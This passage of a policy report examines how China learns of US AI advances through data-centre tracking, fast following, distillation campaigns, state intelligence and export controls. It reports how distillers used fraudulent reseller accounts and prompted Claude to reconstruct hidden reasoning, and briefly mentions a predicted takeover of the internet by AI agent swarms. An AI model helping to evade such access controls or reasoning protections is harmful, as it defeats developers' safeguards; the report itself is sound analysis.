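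Musk's company was quick, partly because it started with an existing warehouse. Across the sites that Epoch AI tracks, construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026). Adding the same 90-day run gives an observer at least 15 months' notice before the model exists, and almost four years in the slowest cases. By contrast, the public learned of the abilities of GPT-4, o1 and Mythos Preview one to ten months after they were in use or development. A government that watched construction instead of waiting for announcements could use the extra time to build its own data centres, if it could get the chips despite American export controls.

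Watching data centres gives early notice only of capacity. It shows that a laboratory will soon be able to train a larger model, not that it has made an advance. Of the four levels of visibility, this comes closest to existence. The size of the training run also sets a loose upper limit on capability, but watching data centres provides neither the method nor a copy.

Large data centres are also too common for a new one to indicate any particular advance. The computing power of the largest single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, and Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) counts more than 350 publicly announced projects of over 100 MW since early 2021. An official in Beijing who treated each project as a sign of a breakthrough would raise the alarm constantly, which is one reason to doubt that states could use data centres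 alone to decide when a rival had gone too far. The official would still need someone inside the laboratory, or access to its computers, to learn which building held the important model and when that model first worked.

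## How fast do Chinese developers match an American advance, and what explains the speed?

Chinese companies' models offer indirect evidence of what those companies knew. A developer that matches an American advance sooner than it could have using only public information probably had help. But speed also depends on skill, chips and how much of the work the developer had already done, so a fast match justifies looking for a leak but doesn't prove there was one.

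### From o1 to R1

OpenAI's o1 is the clearest case, because outsiders know roughly when each step happened. OpenAI was working on the project by November 2023, when news of it leaked under the name Q*, and released a preview of o1 in September 2024. DeepSeek released a preview of its first reasoning model in November 2024 and the finished model, R1, with open weights in January 2025.

| Counting from | To DeepSeek's preview | To R1 |
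|---|---|---|
| The Q* leak, November 2023 | 12 months | 14 months |
| The o1 preview, September 2024 | 2 months | 4 months |

Two months looks too short for both research and training. Even a rival that understood a closed model's innovations on release day would need perhaps three months for a new training run, according to Epoch AI. If DeepSeek's preview had needed such a run, the company would have had to start it in August, before o1 came out.

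DeepSeek probably already had what it needed to build R1. A developer can train an existing language model further with reinforcement learning, which in 2024 used far less compute than the original training run. DeepSeek also had a suitable reinforcement-learning method, GRPO, which its researchers published in a February 2024 paper on mathematical reasoning and later used for R1.

The ten months before o1's release are better evidence of what DeepSeek knew than the two months after it. If DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's method in November 2023, it could have built a reasoning model before o1 appeared. It released none, so either it lacked the method or it didn't trust the method enough to commit scarce compute to it. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and Anthropic and xAI followed in February 2025. DeepSeek was quicker than all three, but the close timing suggests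 that o1's public release prompted all four companies.

Epoch AI also estimates that R1 took less compute to train than o1, at 4 × 10^24 FLOP compared with a speculative 4 × 10^25. The difference could come from good engineering, from DeepSeek's use of another developer's model, or from an overestimate of o1's compute.

### How far behind are Chinese models now?

Most published comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. This is close to comparing China with America, because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models.

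Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long the best open-weight models take to match the scores of the best closed ones. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that this lag had averaged four months since January 2026 and had widened slightly since October 2025. The average gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Two narrower comparisons in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found lags between four and eight months.

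| What the testers compared | Measured by | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad index, best open-weight models | Epoch AI | October 2025 | 3 months |
| The same index | Epoch AI | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Broad set of benchmarks, DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | Epoch AI | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Cyber index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

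The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, estimates the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, which is consistent with the last row. CAISI's evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the latest by the American government, is preliminary. Its estimate of K3's cyber ability is less certain than those for other models because it comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

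The choice of tests probably explains part of the difference between Epoch AI's four months and CAISI's eight. *How far behind are open models*, by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's figure gives roughly CAISI's. Developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured server would make a model look worse than it is.

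These lags aren't reaction times, since a company that never looked at an American model could still trail by four months because it started later or had fewer chips. The index measures the gap between two groups that are both improving, whereas the o1 case measures how long one developer took to match one identifiable advance.

The lags also run from one public release to another, and companies on both sides hold models back before releasing them. The lag between the two sides' internal work would be:

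*measured lag + months the American model stayed internal − months the Chinese model stayed internal*

For o1 and DeepSeek's preview, the total lag is 12 months, minus however long DeepSeek had its own model before showing it. That counts the 2 months between the public releases and the 10 months OpenAI had the advance before releasing it. A developer can therefore match a release quickly even if it learned of the laboratory's advance late.

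### Four explanations for fast following

A Chinese developer can catch up in four ways, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery | Chinese developers sometimes get there first, and their results don't bunch up after American releases | Every match follows an American release |
| Knowing that the thing is possible | Many teams succeed within months of an announcement, by various methods, even without access to the model | A match before anyone outside had heard of the advance |
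| Distillation | Catching up starts once outsiders can query the model and goes furthest on skills that its answers display | Equally fast matching of models that nobody outside can query |
| Stolen or carried methods | Matches of advances that are still secret, or unpublished design choices that outsiders couldn't infer from a model's answers | Developers match only what is already public |

Several of these explanations can apply to the same model. DeepSeek had the training method GRPO before o1 appeared, which supports independent discovery, but it released a reasoning model only after OpenAI had shown the approach worked. Epoch AI also credits DeepSeek with MLA, an innovation in model design, and thinks a shortage of chips pushes developers to look for savings. But it notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed modern transformer-based language models, scaling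 laws and reasoning models.

Epoch AI compares the second explanation to the four-minute mile. Once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others know it can be done and put real effort into it. Epoch's example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

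Academics took about seven months to approach the performance of DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, and they did it without a spy inside the company. The best open-weight models now take about as long to match closed ones on cyber tasks, so a Chinese company's seven-month match can't prove theft. The comparison is imperfect because AlphaFold 2 took far less compute to train than a modern language model, and one success doesn't show how many other attempts failed. But it does show that capable people can get a long way from knowing that a problem has a solution.

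The fourth explanation is the hardest to test. A Chinese model that used an unpublished American training technique that nobody could infer from a model's answers would be strong evidence for it, but nobody has publicly identified one. The best-known senior researchers to leave American laboratories for Chinese companies did so in 2025 or later and didn't join DeepSeek, so their departures can't explain R1.

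### How distillation works

Google researchers introduced distillation in 2015 for models that recognised images and speech. Helen Toner's *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026) explains that developers of language models now often use it to generate training data. Toner is the interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board until 2023. She notes that companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, and that academics often distil commercial models for research.

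A developer that wants a better coding model might write thousands of programming tasks, send them to Claude and keep the answers that pass automatic tests. It then trains its own model to imitate those answers. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also describes three further uses:

- Copying reasoning. The developer gets the stronger model to write out its intermediate steps and trains on those as well as on the answer.
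- Cleaning data. The stronger model removes duplicates, mistakes and poor writing from a training set.
- Grading. During reinforcement learning, the stronger model judges whether the weaker one has succeeded. Anyone can check a sum, but judging whether a model has correctly translated a large program into another programming language takes a capable grader.

Many American developers hide their models' reasoning to prevent the first of these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek got around this by showing Claude a completed response and asking it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind it.

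Distillation gives the distiller some of a model's capability but neither its weights nor the recipe that produced it, so it doesn't fit neatly into the four levels of visibility. Toner stresses that nobody can steal a whole model this way.

### The accusations of 2026

According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in a memo on 12 February 2026 that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI also accused the employees of writing code to collect outputs automatically. OpenAI and Microsoft had opened an investigation soon after R1's release a year earlier.

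Anthropic gave more detail on 23 February, counting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic traced the activity through internet addresses and data attached to the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other American companies confirmed some of the pattern on their own systems, but outsiders can't check the logs.

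The size of these campaigns is easier to judge in tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, cited by CNAS, estimates that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, or roughly 9,000 to 25,000 each. At that rate, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1's reasoning into another model takes about 4 billion. MiniMax therefore appears to have taken far more than this requires, and DeepSeek somewhat less, at least from Claude.

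The true totals are probably higher. Amazon, for example, promises customers who use Claude through its cloud that it will not share their prompts or the model's answers with Anthropic. CNAS warns that this may prevent developers from detecting distillation there, and that when a company splits its requests among several providers, each sees only a fraction of them.

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, made the accusation official in a memo. He wrote that foreign entities based mainly in China were running "industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), he warned that this let them release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal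 US AI technology* (2026) reported that he also conceded the copies don't reproduce the full capabilities of the originals.

The broadest accusation came on 8 September in advisory AA26-251A, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). In it, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development and say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Anthropic's Fable 5. Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning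 capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

The agencies also write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they cite no evidence where they make this claim. Even if the claim is correct, an official could know that companies distil American models, a practice that newspapers had covered for more than a year, without ordering it or receiving any of the results.

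### Did distillation produce R1?

Many American officials believe that DeepSeek distilled OpenAI's models to create R1. A House committee concluded in 2025 that it had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation, a finding Mahmood repeated to the committee in April 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. According to an article in Just Security, the disclosures of February 2026 made clear that engineering alone didn't explain China's apparent efficiency.

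The September advisory supports this less than it appears to. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, the language model underlying R1. Most of them, including Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025, the end of the period the agencies give for this activity. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were clearly available in time, and neither is a reasoning model like o1, which isn't on the list.

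The agencies may be referring to later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025. In that case the list helps explain how DeepSeek kept up, but not how it matched o1 within four months. DeepSeek may well have used answers from GPT-4o to improve V3, which would have made R1 better and cheaper, but it wouldn't have learned from those answers how to train a model to reason.

### How much does it help?

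DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, R1 scored 79.8 percent. A distilled Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9 percent. Epoch AI has made the most careful public attempt to measure the benefit of distillation. It estimated that, without distillation, a developer would need several times as much compute for initial training to get the same results on one set of science questions, and far more on one set of mathematics problems.

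Epoch AI doubts that such savings extend to everything a model does. In a broader case, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. From this and similar evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs several-fold. It doesn't think this cancels out the leading American companies' compute advantage. Distilled models may also do better on benchmarks than in general use, and a developer that wants strong reasoning still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

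CNAS explains why outsiders can't estimate the contribution of distillation much more precisely. A clean test would mean training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the American outputs, which would require the company's private data and hundreds of millions of dollars of computing. Chinese models come closer to American ones on coding and science than on abstract puzzles, but this pattern has two possible explanations. Distillation could produce it, because coding skill is easier to extract, but so could a company with few chips concentrating on skills that customers pay for.

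CNAS still considers distillation a major cause of Chinese progress. It argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market wouldn't go to this trouble if distillation didn't help, and quotes a Fudan University researcher who says that Chinese AI companies must break free from their "reliance on shortcuts". This is good evidence that distillation helps but weaker evidence of how much, since a company would also go to some trouble for a modest saving.

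Toner told the Senate that there is strong evidence of Chinese distillation, but that several other factors, including Chinese engineers' inventiveness, hacking and insiders, are "at least as important". She thinks it unlikely that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies can follow so closely. Her position fits the public evidence better than the agencies' "critical core" claim, because nobody has measured how much distillation contributes and there are other good explanations for the o1 case. The agencies may have secret evidence that would change this assessment.

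### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson calls distillation a neutral technique that companies everywhere use and says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry accused Washington of double standards and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It also objected that security agencies were intervening in ordinary commerce on behalf of private companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*.

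Beijing had already made the charge of double standards in July, when it accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning attributed China's progress to self-reliance.

The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and the American agencies agree that it is legitimate in itself. They object that the companies got access through disguised accounts, in breach of the developers' terms. A company can generally download a Chinese open-weight model without disguising itself. In Xinhua's report, the ministry doesn't address the fraudulent accounts, and Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory.

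### Nothing to distil before access

Distillation requires a model's answers, so nobody could have used fraudulent accounts to collect examples of o1's reasoning during the ten months when the model was available only inside OpenAI. Evidence of distillation is therefore not evidence that a Chinese company knew about a model before its release.

Chinese developers can start targeting a new American model almost as soon as they have access to it. Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was monitoring MiniMax's campaign, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026. By July, Kratsios was accusing Moonshot of trying to extract that model's capabilities, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, and by early September the agencies were describing Kimi K3 as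 partly a product of Fable 5's data. If the agencies are right, Moonshot took about three months at most to go from first access to a finished model.

Some customers can get access to a model before its general release, as happened with Mythos Preview, and a distiller that controlled one of their accounts could start then. It would collect less material than after a general release, because a laboratory can watch a few dozen customers more closely than millions.

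OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is a better test of the four explanations than o1 was. Rivals can read its proofs but can't query it. They could train on the proofs, but 722 manuscripts are very little data compared with the 16 million exchanges Anthropic counted. If a Chinese developer matches the model before OpenAI releases it, distillation can't be the main reason.

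## What does China's government itself know, and what does it do with it?

The strength of Chinese companies' models is a poor guide to what the government knows, because companies don't have to tell officials how they match American models, and intelligence services may not share what they steal with them. The American agencies that issued the September advisory think Beijing probably knew about the distillation campaigns, but that would only mean it knew what Chinese companies were doing. Evidence that the government learns of American advances before the public does has to come from its own agencies and from what officials have said and done.

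### Who collects and who interprets

Mint lists three official collectors of intelligence: the Ministry of State Security (MSS), the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, and the intelligence departments of the People's Liberation Army. Private contractors and hackers often work with them. Most of the public record on AI concerns the MSS, and much of it is allegation, such as MI5's claim that the MSS received research from British universities.

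Much of the state's work on foreign technology uses only public information. The Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, which belongs to the science ministry, has collected and analysed foreign research since the 1950s. The Chinese word *qingbao* can mean either information or intelligence, and institutes like this one combine the work of a library with that of an intelligence service. Their analysts could easily follow system cards, court filings and Epoch AI's database. What they tell China's leaders about American laboratories isn't public.

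Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, conclude that the state is involved throughout Chinese AI and that nearly every Chinese technology programme draws on foreign know-how. They described the work of some 30 organisations using public Chinese websites and papers, and proposed that the United States set up a permanent system for such monitoring, which it lacked. Chinese analysts could study American laboratories in the same way. But the study came out in July 2022, before ChatGPT, and doesn't document what Beijing knows about unreleased models.

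Ministries also examine American products directly. In July 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced that it had found security risks in some versions of Claude Code (Dima 2026, *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea*). Developers were already using the program, so the ministry's engineers needed only a copy to examine it.

Scholars at Chinese state universities and think tanks read American policy documents and meet Americans at conferences. For example, an analysis published by Fudan University cites the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan as evidence that Washington has moved from restricting Chinese technology to competing for global dominance in AI.

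AI companies can give officials practical knowledge of models. *China's Mythos Moment*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, describes regular informal contact between developers and regulators. Chinese researchers follow Anthropic's work closely, according to ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. An official who can't interpret an American system card can therefore ask someone who has studied it.

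### Foresight or reaction?

An official statement or action is evidence of advance knowledge if it came before the public news or relied on a detail that wasn't public. Otherwise, officials could have learned what they needed from the news.

| Date | What Chinese officials, companies or scholars did | What was already public |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Premier Li Qiang met DeepSeek's founder, among others | OpenAI had released its o1 preview four months earlier |
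| April 2026 | A think-tank representative asked Anthropic to give Beijing access to Mythos | Anthropic had announced the model |
| 24 June 2026 | Chinese companies started a joint cyber-defence plan | 78 days had passed since the announcement |
| By early July 2026 | Officials met Alibaba and ByteDance about restricting access to their best models | Newspapers had covered Mythos for three months |
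| 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin named Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats | Both models were public knowledge |

The success of DeepSeek, a Chinese company, drew the leadership's attention. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended the premier's meeting on the day DeepSeek released R1, and in February he and other business leaders met Xi Jinping. Liang could have told them what he understood about reasoning models, but there is no sign that he knew more about o1 than OpenAI had made public.

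Mythos drew a much larger response. La Nación's *China quiso acceder al modelo de IA más avanzado de Anthropic*, a New York Times report in Spanish, describes how the think-tank representative asked Anthropic's staff for access to the model at a meeting in Singapore organised by the Carnegie Endowment, and Anthropic refused. The request didn't formally come from the Chinese government, but governments often use such conversations to prepare for diplomacy. Some Trump administration officials took the request as a sign that Beijing would try every way to get the model.

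The request also suggests that Beijing didn't have Mythos, although the think tank might not have known if the MSS had it. By August, officials in Beijing were worried that America could use such models as weapons, and were asking why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes, according to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*. They were also preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, in case Washington punished Chinese ones.

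However, according to techyes' *China white house anthropic mythos*, Semafor reported in June that the White House had restricted exports of Mythos partly because it feared that a group linked to China had gained access. The White House didn't confirm this. Trump's adviser David Sacks instead attributed the restrictions to a way around the models' safeguards, but Anthropic denied that there was one. If the report is right, somebody in China may have seen first-hand what an American model could do, though the group isn't necessarily part of China's government.

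China's defensive response relied on what Anthropic had published. Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing to let selected companies use Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software. On 24 June, Chinese security companies, chip and software makers, and operators of critical infrastructure started a similar effort named 磐石之盾, roughly "Rock Shield", according to Global Times' *防新型网络攻击，中国启动“磐石之盾”* (2026). They could learn without spying that Mythos could find flaws, but Glasswing's members had a head start of up to 11 weeks and a stronger tool.

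Officials' statements from the summer of 2026 give no clear sign that they knew in advance about the July break-in at Hugging Face. At a conference in June, Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of the industry ministry, said that AI agents might act in unexpected ways and set off chains of failures across networks. Xi told an AI conference in Shanghai in July that AI must always remain under human control. Zhao spoke before the break-in, but he could have given such a general warning without inside information from OpenAI.

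### What Chen Yixin wrote

Chen, the minister of state security, published his article on 13 September. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) calls it one of the clearest accounts so far of how China assesses the dangers of AI. HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密* sets out his six risks:

- hostile forces using fake videos, text and social media accounts to undermine the political system
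- automated discovery of software flaws and production of malware
- more spying and larger leaks of data
- countries with a lead in AI using controls to hold others back
- laws and institutions that can't keep up
- a change in how armies fight

Under the second risk, Chen described Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as models that American companies had recently launched. He didn't need a secret source to write this, but he would be unlikely to reveal one in a magazine, so the article is weak evidence about what his ministry privately knows. He also asked for more research on AI trends and better early warning. This might mean he thinks the government's current understanding is inadequate, although ministers commonly ask for more resources.

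Chen's article came out the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in an essay for a slower pace of AI development, but it may not have been a response. It doesn't mention Amodei's call, and Bloomberg found no sign of coordination. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026), the article also appeared in the magazine's eighth issue of 2026. If the magazine is monthly, Chen probably wrote the article before Amodei's essay appeared. The date may also have been routine, since *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025) reports that Chen had written for a magazine run by the same agency in September 2025.

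Chen's third risk includes Chinese users who put sensitive information into foreign AI products. Dima reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot, a Chinese developer, of exposing such information without its users choosing it, by forwarding their requests to Claude. The requests allegedly included Chinese military surveillance images and confidential company information. If this is accurate, an American lab received Chinese secrets because Moonshot wanted to use its model.

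### Does Beijing want artificial general intelligence?

Officials' expectations for AI partly determine how urgently they treat a report about an American laboratory. In *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, Chan (2026) says Chinese policymakers are aiming for broad use of AI rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), commonly understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. He acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, but thinks the industry as a whole cares more about efficiency, adoption and physical uses such as robots.

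The government's AI Plus initiative supports his view. Its six parts are science, industry, consumer products, public welfare, government and international cooperation (Cowhig, 2026, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*). AGI isn't one of them, although the first includes automated research and development, which could eventually extend to research on AI itself.

China's national AI plan of 2017 sets a goal of "first-mover advantage". Hannas and colleagues argue that this implies an ever-widening lead for China, because AI may be able to produce better versions of itself. They infer this from a common phrase that an official could also have used about electric cars. If their reading is right, Chinese planners were already thinking about such a lead nine years before Mythos.

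Part of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* means "general AI". Hannas and colleagues examined hundreds of Chinese documents and concluded that it refers to a search for more broadly capable AI, whether below, at or above human level. An American who always translates the term as AGI may think an official is planning human-level machines when the official meant a more versatile product. But officials and companies sometimes mean something more ambitious. Alibaba's research academy, for example, said in 2021 that it wanted to build the world's leading AGI model.

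Chen's article supports both readings. He describes AI as the main arena of technological competition and calls for a "systemic leap" in China's capabilities, but he also wants an application-oriented approach. The New York Times analysis in Digi24's *Șeful spionilor chinezi avertizează că IA poate fi o amenințare directă* contrasts his concern for the Communist Party's power with the American debate, which has focused on AI escaping human control. Xi raised the issue of human control over AI in July, but that doesn't show he expects one laboratory's AI to improve too quickly for anyone else to catch up.

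Chan's account fits the published plans better. Chen's article and the Rock Shield project show that people in China still treat one AI ability, finding software flaws, as urgent, but a government can worry about that without believing that AGI is near.

The difference matters because officials might have a fact and fail to see its importance. Suppose they learn that Heron, the hypothetical model that finds new security flaws, could break into Chinese power companies, and that it has halved the time its makers need to develop a successor. The first fact is alarming whatever one thinks about AGI, but the second matters most to someone who expects such gains to build on each other. An official who expects AI to spread gradually through factories and hospitals might record it as an ordinary productivity gain, and the government would then do nothing even though it had learned in time that Heron's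 makers were pulling ahead.

### Between a report and a decision

Even an official who would recognise a report's importance has to receive it in time. Suppose an MSS officer gets Heron's test scores at the end of February, a month before its release. If the officer needs two weeks to find an expert who can interpret them, the ministry takes two more to approve a report, and the leaders discuss it two weeks later, the leaders will hear about Heron in mid-April, when they could already have read about it in a newspaper. These delays are invented, but any large government has some form of each step.

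Finding a suitable expert may be difficult. Mint describes an intelligence system that gathers vast amounts of information, often from low-level informants, and someone has to sort through it. A contributor to ChinaTalk sees little sign that the government checks new Chinese models for dangerous cyber or biological abilities. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in the summer of 2026 without apparent close scrutiny, though officials may have examined it privately. If officials rarely test Chinese models, whose developers they can question directly, they will have little practice in judging an American model from a few test scores. The MSS presumably employs people who understand hacking, so it should find cyber abilities easier to assess than training methods.

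Secrecy makes outside help harder to get. An intelligence officer who shows a stolen document to an engineer at Alibaba may reveal where it came from, and removing the identifying details may also remove what the engineer needs to judge it. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk thinks the government is probably wary of bringing researchers with overseas experience into secret projects but has few alternatives. Agencies may also hide sources from each other, so the industry ministry's engineers might never see what the MSS has collected.

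Companies can help inform officials, but they have their own interests. At the June conference, Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" and predicted years of frequent attacks on Chinese infrastructure. He was also launching a product to find software flaws, and he said it had the same abilities as Mythos. According to IT168's *周鸿祎ISC宣布打造中国版Mythos，360联手信创巨头发起“磐石之盾”安全协作计划* (2026), the product had found 3,432 flaws, of which regulators had confirmed 105, or about 3 percent. Many of the unconfirmed flaws may be real, but the count doesn't show that the product equals Mythos. Zhou benefits if officials believe both that the American threat is severe and that his company can meet it.

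Other companies have reasons to play down what they know. If regulators restrict the most powerful Chinese models to domestic use, as Reuters reported they were considering in July, a developer that tells officials its next model will match Mythos could lose its foreign customers. Saying nothing is also risky, because the government might punish a company for releasing a dangerous model without warning. ChinaTalk's contributors expect developers to seek informal approval first. They also point out that nearly everyone qualified to brief the government has a stake in the industry, so officials can't easily find a neutral expert to check what a company tells them.

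American companies' claims create a similar problem. A laboratory may exaggerate how powerful its model is to attract investors, or emphasise the model's dangers to support regulation it favours. US officials disagreed about Mythos and GPT-5.5. According to La Nación, some thought the models had widened America's lead from about six months to between nine months and a year, while others were more cautious. A Chinese analyst who relied only on the first group would give the leadership a much more alarming report than one who relied on the second.

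An analyst could also dismiss a true warning because of who gave it. In his September essay, Amodei predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless researchers slowed down. He also called for continued limits on chip sales to China. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that the state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" the next day, and that the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering the day after. Their suspicion had some basis, since Amodei does want to hold China back. But his support for chip controls doesn't make his prediction about agents wrong, and officials would need their own technical evidence to judge it.

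Chinese media can also introduce errors. The June report in Global Times said that Anthropic had set up Project Glasswing with the US government coordinating, whereas ChinaTalk describes it as Anthropic's project. An official who relied on the newspaper could mistake Anthropic's decision about its customers for a decision by Washington to deny China a defence.

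## Do export controls still work if the ideas leak?

China gets information from published documents, returning researchers, spies and distillation, but a Chinese developer that learns how an American laboratory built a model still needs chips to test the method and train a model with it. Since 2022 the United States has tried to make this testing and training slow and expensive by limiting the chips that Chinese companies can get.

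### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad export-control rule on 7 October 2022, covering advanced AI chips, computers that contain them and some chipmaking equipment (*Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2023). Nvidia responded by designing weaker chips for China, the A800 and H800 (Business Today, *Three affairs, one resignation*). DeepSeek used H800s for V3 and R1 (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, 2026), so R1 is poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American chips.

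In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began judging chips by performance density, roughly computing power relative to size, instead of the speed of their connections to other chips. It also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries to catch goods sent on to China through a third country, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Since November 2023, exporters have also needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world, a requirement BIS confirmed in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips (Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024)).

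The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide and introduced controls on the weights of closed models (Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025). Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*).

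US policy on selling chips to China then changed direction several times. The US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, then allowed them again in July in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent. He kept the ban on the newer Blackwell and Rubin chips.

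The current rule on H200 sales, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January 2026. It replaces a presumption that officials will refuse a licence with a case-by-case review for chips with limited memory speed and a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. An H100 or H200 scores about 16,000. An exporter must show that the sale won't delay American orders, have an independent American laboratory test the chips, and ship no more than half as many to China as to customers in the United States. That cap applies to each product separately, so it doesn't set the overall ratio of American to Chinese compute, because American AI laboratories also buy Blackwell chips.

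Guidance from Beijing turned out to be a bigger obstacle to H200 sales than getting American permission. By May, Commerce had reportedly cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but they held back after that guidance, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wanted companies to use domestic chips and reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities in chips that had passed through the United States. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin (2026), *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

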